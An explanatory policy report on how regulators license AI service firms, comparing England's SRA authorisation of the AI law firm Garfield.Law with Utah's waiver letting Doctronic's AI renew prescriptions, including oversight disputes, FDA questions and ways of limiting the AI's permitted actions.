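# Licensing AI service providers by restricting what the AI may do

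## What a licence does and how AI service firms came to need one

A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Anyone may teach the piano or write advertising copy for money without one, but lawyers, doctors and banks need a licence for at least part of what they do. Until recently, the holder of a professional licence was either a person or a firm whose work people did. In the spring of 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and their firms in England and Wales, authorised a law firm that delivers its service through an AI system. That October, the US state of Utah signed an agreement letting a company use AI to renew patients' prescriptions. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports three new Utah pilots in October 2026, and *AI-native litigation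 firm goes live after SRA approval* (Legal Futures, 2026) reports that an AI-powered firm offering fixed-price litigation opened in England a month later.

Garfield.Law, the English firm of 2025, helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court, the branch of the English courts for low-value disputes. Its AI assistant guides the client from the first reminder letter up to trial. Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm* reports that prices start at £2, for a "polite chaser" letter, and that the firm does not advise on the merits of a case.

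The Utah company, Doctronic, runs an online health assistant. Under its agreement with the state, the AI questions a patient who wants to renew a clinician's prescription, then either renews it or passes the case to a physician. It may not prescribe a new medicine, and in the first phase a physician approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy.

### Permission in advance, or liability afterwards

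The usual reason for requiring permission in advance is that clients cannot judge the quality of what they are buying. Somebody whose court claim fails often cannot tell whether the case was weak or the papers were badly prepared, and a patient who receives a prescription cannot tell whether anyone checked it against their other medicines. Economists call such services credence goods, because buyers have to take their quality on trust even after using them. Careful providers struggle to charge for care that clients cannot see, and careless ones undercut them, so a licence sets a minimum standard for the whole market.

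Some harm also cannot be undone by paying damages. SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice to solicitors, says that a lawyer who puts a client's letters into a public AI tool may permanently waive legal professional privilege, the client's right to keep communications with a lawyer confidential. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy applies the same reasoning to medicine in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. It is less willing to test a use of AI the more damage a mistake could do, and less willing still if that damage would be hard to repair.

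The alternative to licensing is liability, which lets anyone offer the service and makes whoever causes harm pay for it. Liability costs little where nothing goes wrong, a court can look at what happened instead of guessing beforehand, and a newcomer does not have to persuade an official before finding a first customer. Licences raise prices, and established professions have often used them to keep competitors out. Paul Philip, then the SRA's chief executive, warned against exclusion when the SRA announced Garfield's approval. He said "we cannot afford to pull up the drawbridge" when so many people and small businesses were struggling to get legal help.

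But liability only works if the injured person notices the injury, can prove what caused it and finds it worth suing, and if the defendant can pay. Mistakes over small debts and routine prescriptions are unlikely to meet most of these conditions. A plumber who loses a £600 claim through a drafting error will not spend £2,000 to sue over it. AI also makes the timing worse, because a fault in a system that handles thousands of cases can spoil all of them before the first complaint arrives, whereas a solicitor who misunderstands a rule spoils only their own files.

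In practice regulators use both tools. The SRA requires every law firm to carry a minimum level of insurance, so that clients who sue successfully can collect damages. Utah leaves patients' right to sue untouched and requires companies in its programme to insure themselves against AI-related claims or prove that they can cover the losses. For Doctronic, Utah relaxes the advance prohibition and sets different advance conditions in its place. The current disagreement is therefore mostly about what regulators should check in advance when software does the work.

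### Crossing the regulatory perimeter

Whether an AI company needs a licence depends on what its system does. The line between activities that need a licence and those that anyone may carry out is called the regulatory perimeter. In English law, Parliament has reserved a short list of legal activities to authorised people and firms. The list includes conducting litigation and speaking for a client in court but, somewhat surprisingly, not general legal advice.

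Much AI legal help therefore lawfully comes from unregulated firms. *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI* (Rose, 2026) reported that ministers had presented four companies as examples of AI widening access to justice, and that three of them were unregulated: the divorce service amicable, the employment-law service Valla, and Contend, whose assistant explains people's rights and helps them prepare documents. Amicable is now also setting up a regulated law firm. A user of Contend and a client of Garfield might well think they were buying similar services, but only Garfield's client is protected by the SRA's insurance rules and has a named solicitor responsible for the service.

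Doctronic needed no special permission to give information through its chatbot. By its own account, the chatbot had handled more than 14 million free conversations since September 2023, and a user who wanted treatment could pay $39 for a video visit with a licensed physician. The company's agreement with Utah covers none of this. Doctronic sought relief from Utah law when it proposed that the AI itself should authorise prescription renewals, which the law reserves for licensed practitioners.

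A firm may also want a licence it does not strictly need. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the SRA, took legal advice on this, and Legal Futures' *Reserved activities rule removed after SRA assurance* quotes the advice that authorisation "confers an entitlement, not an obligation" to do reserved work. The standing of a regulated law firm probably has some value in itself for a start-up asking people to trust a machine with their legal affairs.

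### Licensing a person, a firm or a product

Regulators have traditionally licensed three kinds of thing, and an AI service firm is an awkward fit for each.

The oldest kind of licence is granted to a person. A solicitor or physician passes examinations, trains under supervision, and can lose the right to practise. This assumes that the client gets the judgement the regulator tested, which is no longer true when the judgement comes from an AI system. The AI system cannot hold the licence instead, or be struck off, because it "has no separate legal personality", as the SRA puts it. A licensed solicitor may stand behind the firm, but the licence proves only that solicitor's competence, and the software does most of the work on a typical file.

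A regulator licensing a firm looks at who owns it, how it supervises work and whether it can meet claims. The SRA's rules on authorising firms classify them by whether all the managers and owners are legally qualified, and require a practising address. Another rule requires that a lawyer with at least three years' practice supervise regulated work. These requirements are sensible, but a firm could meet all of them while using a model that invents case law.

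Regulators of medicines and medical devices license the product. They examine a design and the evidence that it works, and suppliers may then sell any number of copies. Licensing AI services this way would at least cover the AI model. But product licensing works best when the product stays the same as the one the regulator tested, and a software firm can change its model at any time. Garfield's clients are also buying a service rather than software. The service comes with duties of confidentiality and rules about conflicts of interest, and the firm is responsible for meeting them.

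Utah's contract with the firm Doctronic shows what happens when a regulator has to rely on the categories it already has. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which was signed despite its title, requires the firm's product to meet most of the duties that Utah law places on a human telehealth provider. It also shields the clinicians whose names go on the renewals from discipline for lending their names to prescriptions for patients they never dealt with. The office's public guidance describes the licensing standards for these professionals as "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the contract, in which the state's licensing division agrees not to enforce several provisions on unprofessional conduct against them, though only for being the named prescriber.

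In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, Zach Boyd, the office's director, said that most practitioners see the lines of who does what in medicine as "kind of sacred", and that his department's job is to redraw such lines. English lawyers have met the same difficulty with client complaints. In *Future of law*, Thomas (2026) quotes Sönke Lund of the International Bar Association, who doubts whether complaints systems are ready for disputes in which no individual lawyer exercised any judgement.

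### Two legal forms: authorisation and waiver

England has answered the problem by treating an AI law firm like any other law firm. LawFairy, an immigration service built largely on coded rules, was the next to win approval after Garfield (in February 2026 according to Thomas, in 2025 according to Rose). An SRA spokesperson said that the regulator had authorised it "in the same way we authorise any law firm we regulate". LexisNexis' *Authorisation & approval* says that a solicitor practice with ordinary SRA authorisation may carry out all reserved legal activities except notarial ones. A law firm's authorisation generally lasts until the regulator revokes it or the firm gives it up, and the SRA announced no end date for Garfield's.

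The SRA can tailor a permission. Legal Futures' *SRA imposes conditions on PwC and Direct Line's ABS licences* describes an older case in which the regulator let an accountancy firm and an insurer own law firms, subject to many conditions. The SRA also waived for both of them a rule against selling mainstream legal services through a separate, unregulated business. In the English system, such conditions and waivers are adjustments to a full licence.

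In Utah, permission consists entirely of the waiver. The state legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and authorized it to negotiate regulatory mitigation agreements. Under Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), such an agreement lets a company use AI "despite a law or rule that might impede or interfere with that use". The head of the agency that regulates the field must also sign the agreement. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing.

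The company gets less than a licence. The Division promises to take no enforcement action over the AI's renewals under the provisions listed in the contract, including the ban on unlicensed practice, as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms. The promise binds only the Division. Federal law still applies, including the Food and Drug Administration's authority over medical software, and an injured patient can still sue. The office may end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and under the statute the company can expect no "property right or license" from taking part.

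The waiver is also short, with a first term limited to 12 months. When Doctronic signed, the law allowed one extension of up to a year, and the contract still provides for only one. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), in force since 6 May 2026, raised the maximum to two, so a waiver can now run for up to three years. The same act created a milder instrument, the joint interpretation agreement, in which the state clarifies how an existing rule applies to an AI product.

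Utah's agreements have time limits because the programme is a regulatory sandbox, in which firms test a service on real customers for a limited time, under special rules and supervision. The idea spread through financial regulation in the 2010s. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it makes these agreements mainly to gather evidence, so that the state can decide whether a rule needs updating. Firms in any regulated field may apply, although health has dominated so far. National Law Review's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* (2026) lists two earlier agreements, one for a school mental-health app and one for a tool that helps to diagnose dental conditions. The EU's AI Act also requires every member state to set up at least one sandbox, but these are for developing and testing systems before they reach the market. Garfield is in neither kind of sandbox. It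 serves ordinary clients under an ordinary authorisation, with some extra oversight in its launch phase.

### The six parts of a scoped licence

Although the two permissions differ, they do a similar job, so this report calls them both scoped licences. A scoped licence is an authorisation or waiver that lets one named firm use AI for a defined set of tasks, on stated conditions. It has six parts: the firm, the product, the permitted tasks, the conditions, the accountable people and the term. By Utah's own account, its agreements specify the firm, product, permitted tasks, conditions and a fixed term, and the clinical ones also name the licensed professionals accountable for what the tool does.

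| Part | Garfield.Law | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | Garfield.Law Ltd | Doctronic, LLC |
| Product | AI litigation assistant | AI system for prescription renewals |
| Permitted tasks | Recovering debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court | Renewing existing prescriptions for listed medicines, for Utah residents |
| Conditions | The SRA's rules for all law firms; the client approves each step | The safety protocol in the contract; monthly reports; physician review in phases |
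| Accountable people | Named regulated solicitors | Licensed physicians named as prescribers |
| Term | No announced end date | 12 months from October 2025, extendable |

The Doctronic column comes almost entirely from one published contract, but the Garfield column does not. The SRA's announcement presented Garfield's limits as facts about the system and the firm's processes, which the SRA had checked before authorising the firm. It mentioned no condition restricting the firm to debt claims. Daniel Lundqvist, another International Bar Association lawyer whom Thomas quotes, reads the SRA as permitting AI-led work only in "narrow, standardised areas of law". That may accurately describe the regulator's attitude, but the usual authorisation is legally wide. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that at launch Garfield was already considering small housing disrepair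 claims as its next line of work. An ordinary English authorisation would already cover that work unless the SRA had attached a condition, whereas Doctronic would need the state's written agreement for a comparable move. Garfield's narrow scope therefore seems to rest mainly on how its founders built the product and what they told the regulator about it.

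## What regulators examine before they say yes

The SRA took eight months to authorise Garfield, a firm founded by the commercial litigator Philip Young and the physicist Daniel Long. Young told Legal Futures that the process was "very exhaustive" and covered the product, the people and the risks.

The SRA has described its questions only briefly. It asked how the firm would check the quality of its work, keep clients' information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. Any new law firm should expect those questions, though conflicts deserve extra care in a debt-recovery service, where one client may well be trying to collect a debt from another. The SRA also asked about a risk specific to AI, that language models sometimes invent court decisions. Garfield dealt with this by preventing its system from proposing case law.

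Young could cite two years of building and testing, and software that measures the quality of the results as the system runs. He also planned a staggered launch, in which he would read every document at first and only samples later. The UK Government's *Illustrative use cases for the Legal Services AI Growth Lab*, written to promote a scheme that helps legal technology firms work within the rules, adds that the SRA agreed arrangements for monitoring how the tool worked in practice. That account makes the review seem partly like coaching, because Garfield asked the SRA to help it understand how an AI service could meet its rules, and built in controls as the talks went on. Neither the SRA nor the government mentions any tests that the regulator ran on the system.

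### Licence conditions or design choices

The Law Gazette reported that the SRA had set two conditions that do not appear in Garfield's licence: Garfield must not propose case law, and it must get the client's approval for every step. According to the SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)*, the regulator granted the licence on 14 March 2025, some weeks before announcing it in May. The licence covers five reserved activities: appearing in court, conducting litigation, preparing certain property documents, probate work and administering oaths. Its terms are the general conditions for licensed bodies, any obligations under the SRA's rules or legislation, and a permission to do some related financial work. They do not mention AI, case law, small claims or the £10,000 limit.

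The limits are therefore design features, as the SRA's announcement had suggested. If Garfield's engineers switched on case-law suggestions, the firm would break no specific condition on the register. The SRA could still act under its general rules or add a condition, but it would first have to notice the change, so its ability to respond depends a good deal on monitoring.

The SRA's review of LawFairy, the immigration service, depended on whether the regulator could inspect how the system reaches its answers. In Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA*, LawFairy's founder, Raj Panasar, says the key moment came when the SRA "understood that the rules are embedded into the system" and that its decisions were auditable. The software always gives the same result for the same facts, and Panasar says testers, including immigration lawyers, had tried it thousands of times.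 He considers systems that produce statistically likely answers "fundamentally unsuitable for regulated legal work".

The SRA evidently disagrees, since it had already authorised Garfield, which uses a language model. The two designs are more alike than Panasar's remark suggests, though. Young told Thomas that a rule-based system keeps overall control of Garfield's language model, so in both cases the SRA had some fixed rules to examine. But the lawyer Sönke Lund pointed out to Thomas that software built on fixed rules may not detect when a client's facts trigger an exception that nobody coded.

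### Utah's four steps

Utah publishes far more about its reviews. Its statutory standard, which FindLaw's *Regulatory mitigation eligibility requirements* reproduces under an earlier section number, is fairly permissive. A product must offer substantial consumer benefits that "may outweigh" the identified risks, and the company needs an effective plan to monitor those risks and a suitably limited test. Under the same provision, the office "may consult" other agencies and outside experts but does not have to.

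A company begins with an informal conversation and a proposal of two to ten pages. If the idea survives, it submits a second proposal, typically of 20 to 50 pages, on the product, its evidence and its risks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the vetting of clinical products in four steps:

1. **Scope review.** The office's staff establish what the AI would do, which rules the company wants relaxed and how serious the clinical risks look. They also list what the company has left unclear.
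2. **Independent clinicians.** Current or former practitioners, along with the office's advisory network, judge whether the protocol is sound medicine and whether the evidence and safeguards are good enough.
3. **The licensing boards.** The office presents the proposal to an AI working group of the state's Medical Licensing Board, and to other boards where relevant.
4. **Required revisions.** The company rewrites its rules on eligible patients, permitted medicines and escalation, the point at which the system must stop and pass a case to a human professional. Most applicants go through several rounds.

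The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* requires a company to demonstrate its product or supply a version that staff can try to break. A company using generative AI must also submit the test cases from its own attempts to break the product. The office reads the customer terms, privacy policy and insurance policy too. It does not require a good answer to every item in its scoring rubric, and generally accepts "concrete commitments" to build a safeguard later. When a safeguard is still to be built, checking the finished product matters as much as reviewing the proposal.

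The Division of Professional Licensing usually has to sign clinical agreements too, which gives its director a veto. The Medical Licensing Board, where the practising clinicians sit, only advises the division. Third-party evaluators approved by the office will also vet new proposals on clinical and technical grounds.

### The medical board's call for suspension

Utah did not announce its October 2025 agreement with Doctronic until 6 January 2026, according to Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The state's medical board heard about the pilot once it was live. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), "We were essentially told: 'Yes this is going on.'" He said the board had no say.

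On 20 April, 11 of the Utah Medical Licensing Board's 14 members (eight physicians and three physician assistants) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because someone has to consider side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). A patient who keeps renewing without that assessment could spend months or years on the wrong treatment. They also complained about procedure, saying that people with medical backgrounds must review every proposal before launch.

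The state refused the next day. Mark Steinagel, the licensing division's director, and Zach Boyd, the AI office's director, replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. Both sides can be right, because the AI office had consulted those clinicians itself and the board had no part in the review.

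Steinagel and Boyd refused mainly because a physician still approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. That addresses the worry about immediate harm fairly well, but does much less to address the worry about later phases, when the AI would send renewals by itself. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory, and added in a footnote that the board should have produced such a letter in a public meeting. More usefully, they invited the board to examine the pilot's data and comment on future proposals.

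Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it was taking part "in the process as designed". Its founders had argued in a blog post that the status quo was the bigger danger, since 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines. Researchers have published that estimate, but people stop taking medicines for many reasons, including cost and side effects, and faster renewals help only some of these people. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) backed the call for suspension. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, urged the board to push for strong safeguards.

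The pilot continued, but the state changed it. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's full medical record. The office accepted much of the critics' case. Doctronic relied on a pharmacy dispensing record, which shows what a patient collected but not their latest kidney test or a new diagnosis, and these gaps matter most in the long-term conditions the pilot covers.

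The office still rejected a strict requirement. It cited an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and noted that doctors, telehealth companies and pharmacists often renew medicines without full records. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and record why any of them declined. It also wanted Doctronic to drop flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, to screen patients on blood thinners for signs of bleeding, and to delete a clause in its terms of service saying it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital from the formulary, the list of medicines the system may handle, and tightened the test for leaving the first phase.

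These changes support the board's complaint about procedure more than its demand for suspension. Utah clinicians reviewed the formulary before launch and had several riskier medicines removed. They left flecainide on it, and members of the medical and pharmacy boards objected within months. A wider review before launch would probably have caught the problem. That review would have been a small burden on the state, especially since nearly three months passed between signing and announcement.

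The Utah Medical Board discussed its own role on 18 June, according to its *Meeting Minutes* (2026). Board member Jonathan Olsen suggested a working group. Representatives of the Federation of State Medical Boards, the national association of such boards, said that their guidance treats AI as a tool to assist a clinician and does not cover autonomous use. James Sutton, a physician assistant on the board, objected that the discussion had started from "how do we do this" rather than "should we do this".

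The working group is now the third of Utah's four steps, but Doctronic signed its agreement about eight months before that meeting, so the agreement cannot have gone through the group. In October 2026, Utah took its next big step by letting the company Nolla Health use AI to write first prescriptions for acne, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. That decision did go through the working group, according to the office. In *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026), the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman expects that similar disputes between agencies may break out in Arizona, Delaware and Texas.

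### The unresolved federal question

Federal law on medical devices, which Utah cannot waive, may well cover Doctronic's software. American states regulate the practice of medicine, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical products. Doctronic says that its AI is practising medicine, which would mean that only the state regulates it. For *AI doctors are coming. Should FDA make sure they're safe?*, Aguilar (2026) asked more than a dozen executives, legal scholars and policy experts about this claim. He concluded that the law was much less clear than the company suggested, and that Doctronic might be planning to market a device without authorisation.

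The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that Congress has exempted some software that supports clinical decisions, such as software that gives recommendations to a health professional and lets that professional independently review the basis for them. Doctronic can at least argue that its AI only recommends while a physician checks each renewal. That argument looks much weaker once the AI sends renewals straight to pharmacies, because no professional reviews the decision before it takes effect. Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026) describes a similar distinction in the FDA's revised guidance of January 2026, which relaxed the agency's approach to some decision-support software but kept its oversight of software that substitutes for clinical judgement.

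So far nobody has forced a decision on whether federal law allows the later phases. Doctronic's executives would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer whether they had sought the FDA's permission, and its co-founder Adam Oskowitz said "we try not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side". An FDA spokesperson said the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots. The Utah office says it coordinates with federal partners, but its agreements do not affect the FDA's powers, so it could approve the pilot without settling that federal question.

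In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It proposed assessing them somewhat like doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical settings. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Utah has already adopted roughly this approach.

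The FDA has not decided whom to compare the AI with. It suggests either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the median practicing clinician, and a product could pass the second test while failing the first. The FDA's paper is not guidance and is not binding, though Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* advises companies that had assumed the FDA did not regulate them to reconsider.

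Boyd's office has suggested a way for the FDA and the state to share the work. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the June board meeting, includes a long-term model based on physician licensing. The FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would police the AI from then on. Utah cannot put this model in place without the FDA.

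### What a review can establish

Reviewers can learn a lot from a written proposal. They can see which patients and medicines the company wants to include, when the system should call a physician, who is responsible, and whether the insurance covers AI. They can also spot medical mistakes in the protocol. If ordinary code enforces a limit, such as a ban on controlled substances, engineers can inspect the code and confirm that the limit holds. Utah now requires rules-based limits of this kind in any proposal for AI to write new prescriptions.

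Reviewers cannot learn from a document how often a language model will misjudge a case that falls within its limits. A model can respond differently to the same complaint worded differently, and patients will use wording that no test author thought of. Nikhil Jaiswal, a researcher who spoke at the board's June meeting, argued that regulators should consider a tool's possible outputs as well as the current product. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring report that the FDA is looking at the risk of conversational devices over whole, realistic exchanges with a patient.

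Testing the product helps, but it takes many tests to rule out a rare error. If reviewers try 100 realistic cases and find no dangerous mistakes, the true rate of such mistakes could still be almost 3%, since a system with that error rate would pass all 100 cases about one time in 20. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include about 300 dangerous decisions. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the reviewers would need about 3,000 cases without a dangerous mistake, and the cases would have to resemble the ones that real patients bring.

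The public evidence for Doctronic was much thinner than this. As of July 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer found only one publication about its technology, a paper by the company's own scientists that nobody had independently reviewed. In the paper, the AI's diagnoses matched those of human doctors in 80% of 500 telehealth consultations. Diagnosing a new complaint is also a different task from deciding whether an old prescription is still safe. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, said that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before launch, and that "mostly they're accepting the company's word on good faith".

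Utah can reply that it runs pilots to collect such data, and that physicians catch the errors in the meantime. This is a reasonable defence of starting with full physician review, but it does not fully answer Bressman's point. Doctronic could probably have tested its system on old renewal requests and compared the results with physicians' decisions, without involving live patients.

Even if the evidence were better, Utah would have few people to review it. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes the pilot's overseers as five AI specialists, none of them doctors. By June 2026 the office had about 40 new proposals to evaluate. If all of them reached the second stage, the office would have to read between 800 and 2,000 pages of clinical and technical argument, not counting revisions.

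The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy relies on volunteers for medical judgement. Its *Call for Reviewers* (2026) offers no pay and asks for an assessment within about a week, usually given in conversation with staff. Written comments are optional, and the office keeps reviewers' names secret unless they ask otherwise. Secrecy may protect a reviewer from an angry applicant, but it also prevents outsiders from checking for ties to the company, and an opinion given only in conversation leaves little to examine if a patient is later harmed. Primary care and family medicine, the field closest to Doctronic's work, is first on the list of specialities the office particularly needs.

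The third-party evaluators should relieve some of this pressure. In June, Boyd's office also asked the medical board to help it work through the 40 proposals, two months after most of the board's members had called for the Doctronic pilot to stop.

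## Restricting what the AI may do

A regulator with few reviewers cannot check every answer an AI system might give, but it can limit what the system may do. A system's action space is the set of actions it is able or allowed to take. A family doctor's action space includes examining, diagnosing, prescribing and referring. Doctronic's system has permission for one small part of this, renewing prescriptions that a clinician has already written. When the action space is narrower, reviewers have fewer kinds of mistake to look for, and the same number of test cases covers a larger share of the space.

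### Six kinds of limit

The most common limit is a task list. Under Doctronic's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the system handles only 30-, 60- or 90-day prescription renewals. It may not start a new prescription or change a treatment plan. Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic with its own Utah agreement, has a similar list. Its AI supports refills for stable patients and "does not diagnose, prescribe new medications, or adjust doses", according to the office's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*. Task lists work best when the tasks are clearly defined. For example, anyone can see whether a renewal repeats the old dose, but deciding whether a patient is stable takes judgment.

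Garfield's limit of £10,000 per claim is a value cap. It matches the normal ceiling for the small claims court, so judges also enforce it. A cap is easy to check when a case starts, but the amount in dispute can change later. In an article for the Law Society of Scotland, Corsino San Miguel lists handling counterclaims among the system's functions. A builder who sues over a £3,000 invoice may face a £15,000 counterclaim for bad workmanship, which would probably take the case out of the small claims court. A cap also limits the loss in each case but not the total loss when one fault affects many cases.

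Garfield's system is also barred from proposing case law. Much of the rule's appeal is its simplicity, since the firm does not need to tell real court decisions from invented ones if it blocks both. Software can recognise the standard format of case citations, although such a filter would miss a vague claim that "the courts have long held" something. The ban is a minor limitation in small debt cases, which mostly depend on facts, but a firm handling appeals could hardly work under it.

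Nolla Health, the acne company, restricts its system to a fixed list of treatments, which is stricter than banning a few. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports the company as saying that the system cannot improvise and selects only from preapproved treatment pathways, using facial images and structured clinical data. The list contains low-risk creams and gels such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. It excludes oral medicines, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that causes birth defects. This design prevents the system from inventing a drug, but the system can still pick the wrong cream or treat someone whose rash is not acne.

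Some limits exclude cases instead of tasks. In a comparison of Legion with Doctronic, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists Legion's "hard stops", which immediately send a patient to a human clinician: suicidality, severe adverse effects, signs of mania, pregnancy and a request for human review. Nolla's system blocks or escalates anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or whose acne scores above 3.5 on a standard 0-to-4 severity scale.

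Even if a computer enforces that cut-off perfectly, the wrong patient can still get treatment if the score is wrong. In Nolla's case, the score probably comes from a model's reading of the photographs. Legion has a similar problem with suicidality. Ordinary code can stop the process when a patient ticks a box, but it takes a model or a person to recognise a hint of suicide in a free-text answer.

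LawFairy, an English immigration firm, has gone furthest by replacing the language model with coded rules. A user answers questions, and the software follows decision pathways through the law on visas, nationality and settlement. Consumers pay £149 for a report on whether they are eligible. Its founder, Raj Panasar, told Legal Futures that he can simply adjust the rules when the law changes, whereas AI models are heavily influenced by the past. That is an advantage, but until he adjusts the rules, every affected user will get the same wrong answer. He also said that the system does not need ongoing supervision. This seems too strong for immigration law, where some tests require judgement. A partner visa, for example, depends on whether a relationship is genuine, and the software cannot decide how much weight to give a couple's answer about whether they live together.

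### A formal test of scope

These limits combine into a single test. Four things describe any proposed action: the task *t*, the case *c* (the client and their circumstances), the output *o* that the system would produce, and the value *v* at stake, which may be a sum of money or a number of days' supply. The licence defines a permitted set for each, called *T*, *C*, *O* and *V*. The rule is then:

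**Allow the action only if *t* ∈ *T*, *c* ∈ *C*, *o* ∈ *O* and *v* ∈ *V*. Otherwise, escalate.**

The symbol ∈ means "belongs to". An action must meet all four conditions. Task lists define *T*, excluded cases shrink *C*, and value caps set the upper limit of *V*. A closed menu lists everything in *O*, and banning an output removes it from the set. LawFairy's coded rules make the system's decisions repeatable but don't add a fifth condition.

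Lawmakers wrote this kind of limited permission for people long before they wrote it for AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy points out in its May memorandum that Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation. The patient must already be using the medicine and have it on file at that pharmacy, and the medicine must not be a controlled substance. The pharmacist may supply either 30 days' worth or the quantity last dispensed.

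The test is strict only if uncertainty counts as failure. For example, a system that cannot tell whether a patient is pregnant should treat her as outside the permitted set. Likewise, under Doctronic's contract, conflicting information triggers escalation.

The test also applies to one action at a time, so a series of permitted actions can add up to something nobody meant to permit. A patient could get ten renewals in a row and go years without seeing a clinician. Doctronic's contract therefore limits the number of renewals before an in-person or telehealth visit, although it leaves the limit for each medicine to "the accepted standard of care". Garfield's cap has the same weakness. A supplier owed £18,000 on two invoices might bring two claims of £9,000, if the court let them stay separate.

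### One renewal from start to finish

Take an invented patient, a woman in rural Utah who takes 20 mg of lisinopril a day for high blood pressure. Under the protocol that Doctronic wrote and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy attached to the contract, her request goes through these steps:

1. She opens a free account, and an outside company checks her identity. This prevents her from collecting the same medicine through several accounts.
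2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. Image-recognition software reads the medicine and dose, and the system matches the name on the label to her identity.
3. The system queries Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy dispensing records. If her doctor has since raised the dose to 40 mg, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.
4. The AI takes an eight-part history. It confirms the medicine and how she takes it, asks what condition it treats and whether it is working, and screens for side effects. It then reviews her other medicines and supplements for interactions, and asks about recent illnesses and laboratory tests, allergies, and symptoms related to the medicine or the condition.
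5. The system checks the formulary, where lisinopril appears as a treatment for high blood pressure and heart failure. The contract makes this check compulsory but gives it no fixed place in the sequence. It would make sense to run it as soon as the photograph has identified the medicine.
6. The AI applies clinical guidelines to everything it has gathered. It approves an unchanged renewal or escalates the case to a physician.

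The request passes all four parts of the formal test: the task is a renewal, the case is a verified Utah resident with no warning signs, the output is a listed medicine at the previous dose, and the value is at most 90 days' supply. For now, a physician must still approve the request before it goes to the pharmacy.

The protocol has a third outcome besides approval and escalation. If the system cannot identify the patient, match her name or read the label, it tells her that it cannot help and gives her an email address for technical support. That is reasonable for a fraudster, but not for a patient whose label has worn off and who has two tablets left. She has a right to ask for a human physician at any point, but this helps her only if the option is still on her screen after the failed check.

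Step 3 can also give false reassurance. According to the office's own memorandum, a doctor may have stopped a medicine at a recent visit while the old prescription still looks active in the dispensing data. If a hospital took this patient off lisinopril last week because of a kidney problem, her bottle, her identity and her pharmacy record would all match. The change would emerge only if she understood it and mentioned it in the step 4 history.

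### The formulary

Public sources give different counts of the medicines in the formulary. The list attached to the signed contract has 192 numbered entries in nine classes, while the office's memorandum gives a figure of about 190. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*, published in March 2026, gives a total of 190 but lists 191, which are all those on the signed list except the lidocaine patch. The later removal of flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in a headache remedy, brings the signed list down to 190 entries if nothing else has changed, but it does not explain the company's figure, because both drugs were still on its March list.

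Many of the entries carry little risk. The list includes vitamin C, melatonin, ibuprofen and several allergy tablets, all of which Americans can buy without a prescription.

Other drugs on the list fit badly with how the state describes the pilot. In Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials told the medical board that the AI only renews prescriptions for "specific chronic conditions". But the list includes a cough-and-cold syrup and ketorolac (listed by Doctronic under the brand name Toradol), a strong painkiller. US labelling limits ketorolac to five days of treatment, while the shortest renewal the system can issue is 30 days. A competent medical history should stop a request for ketorolac, but the formulary check would let it through.

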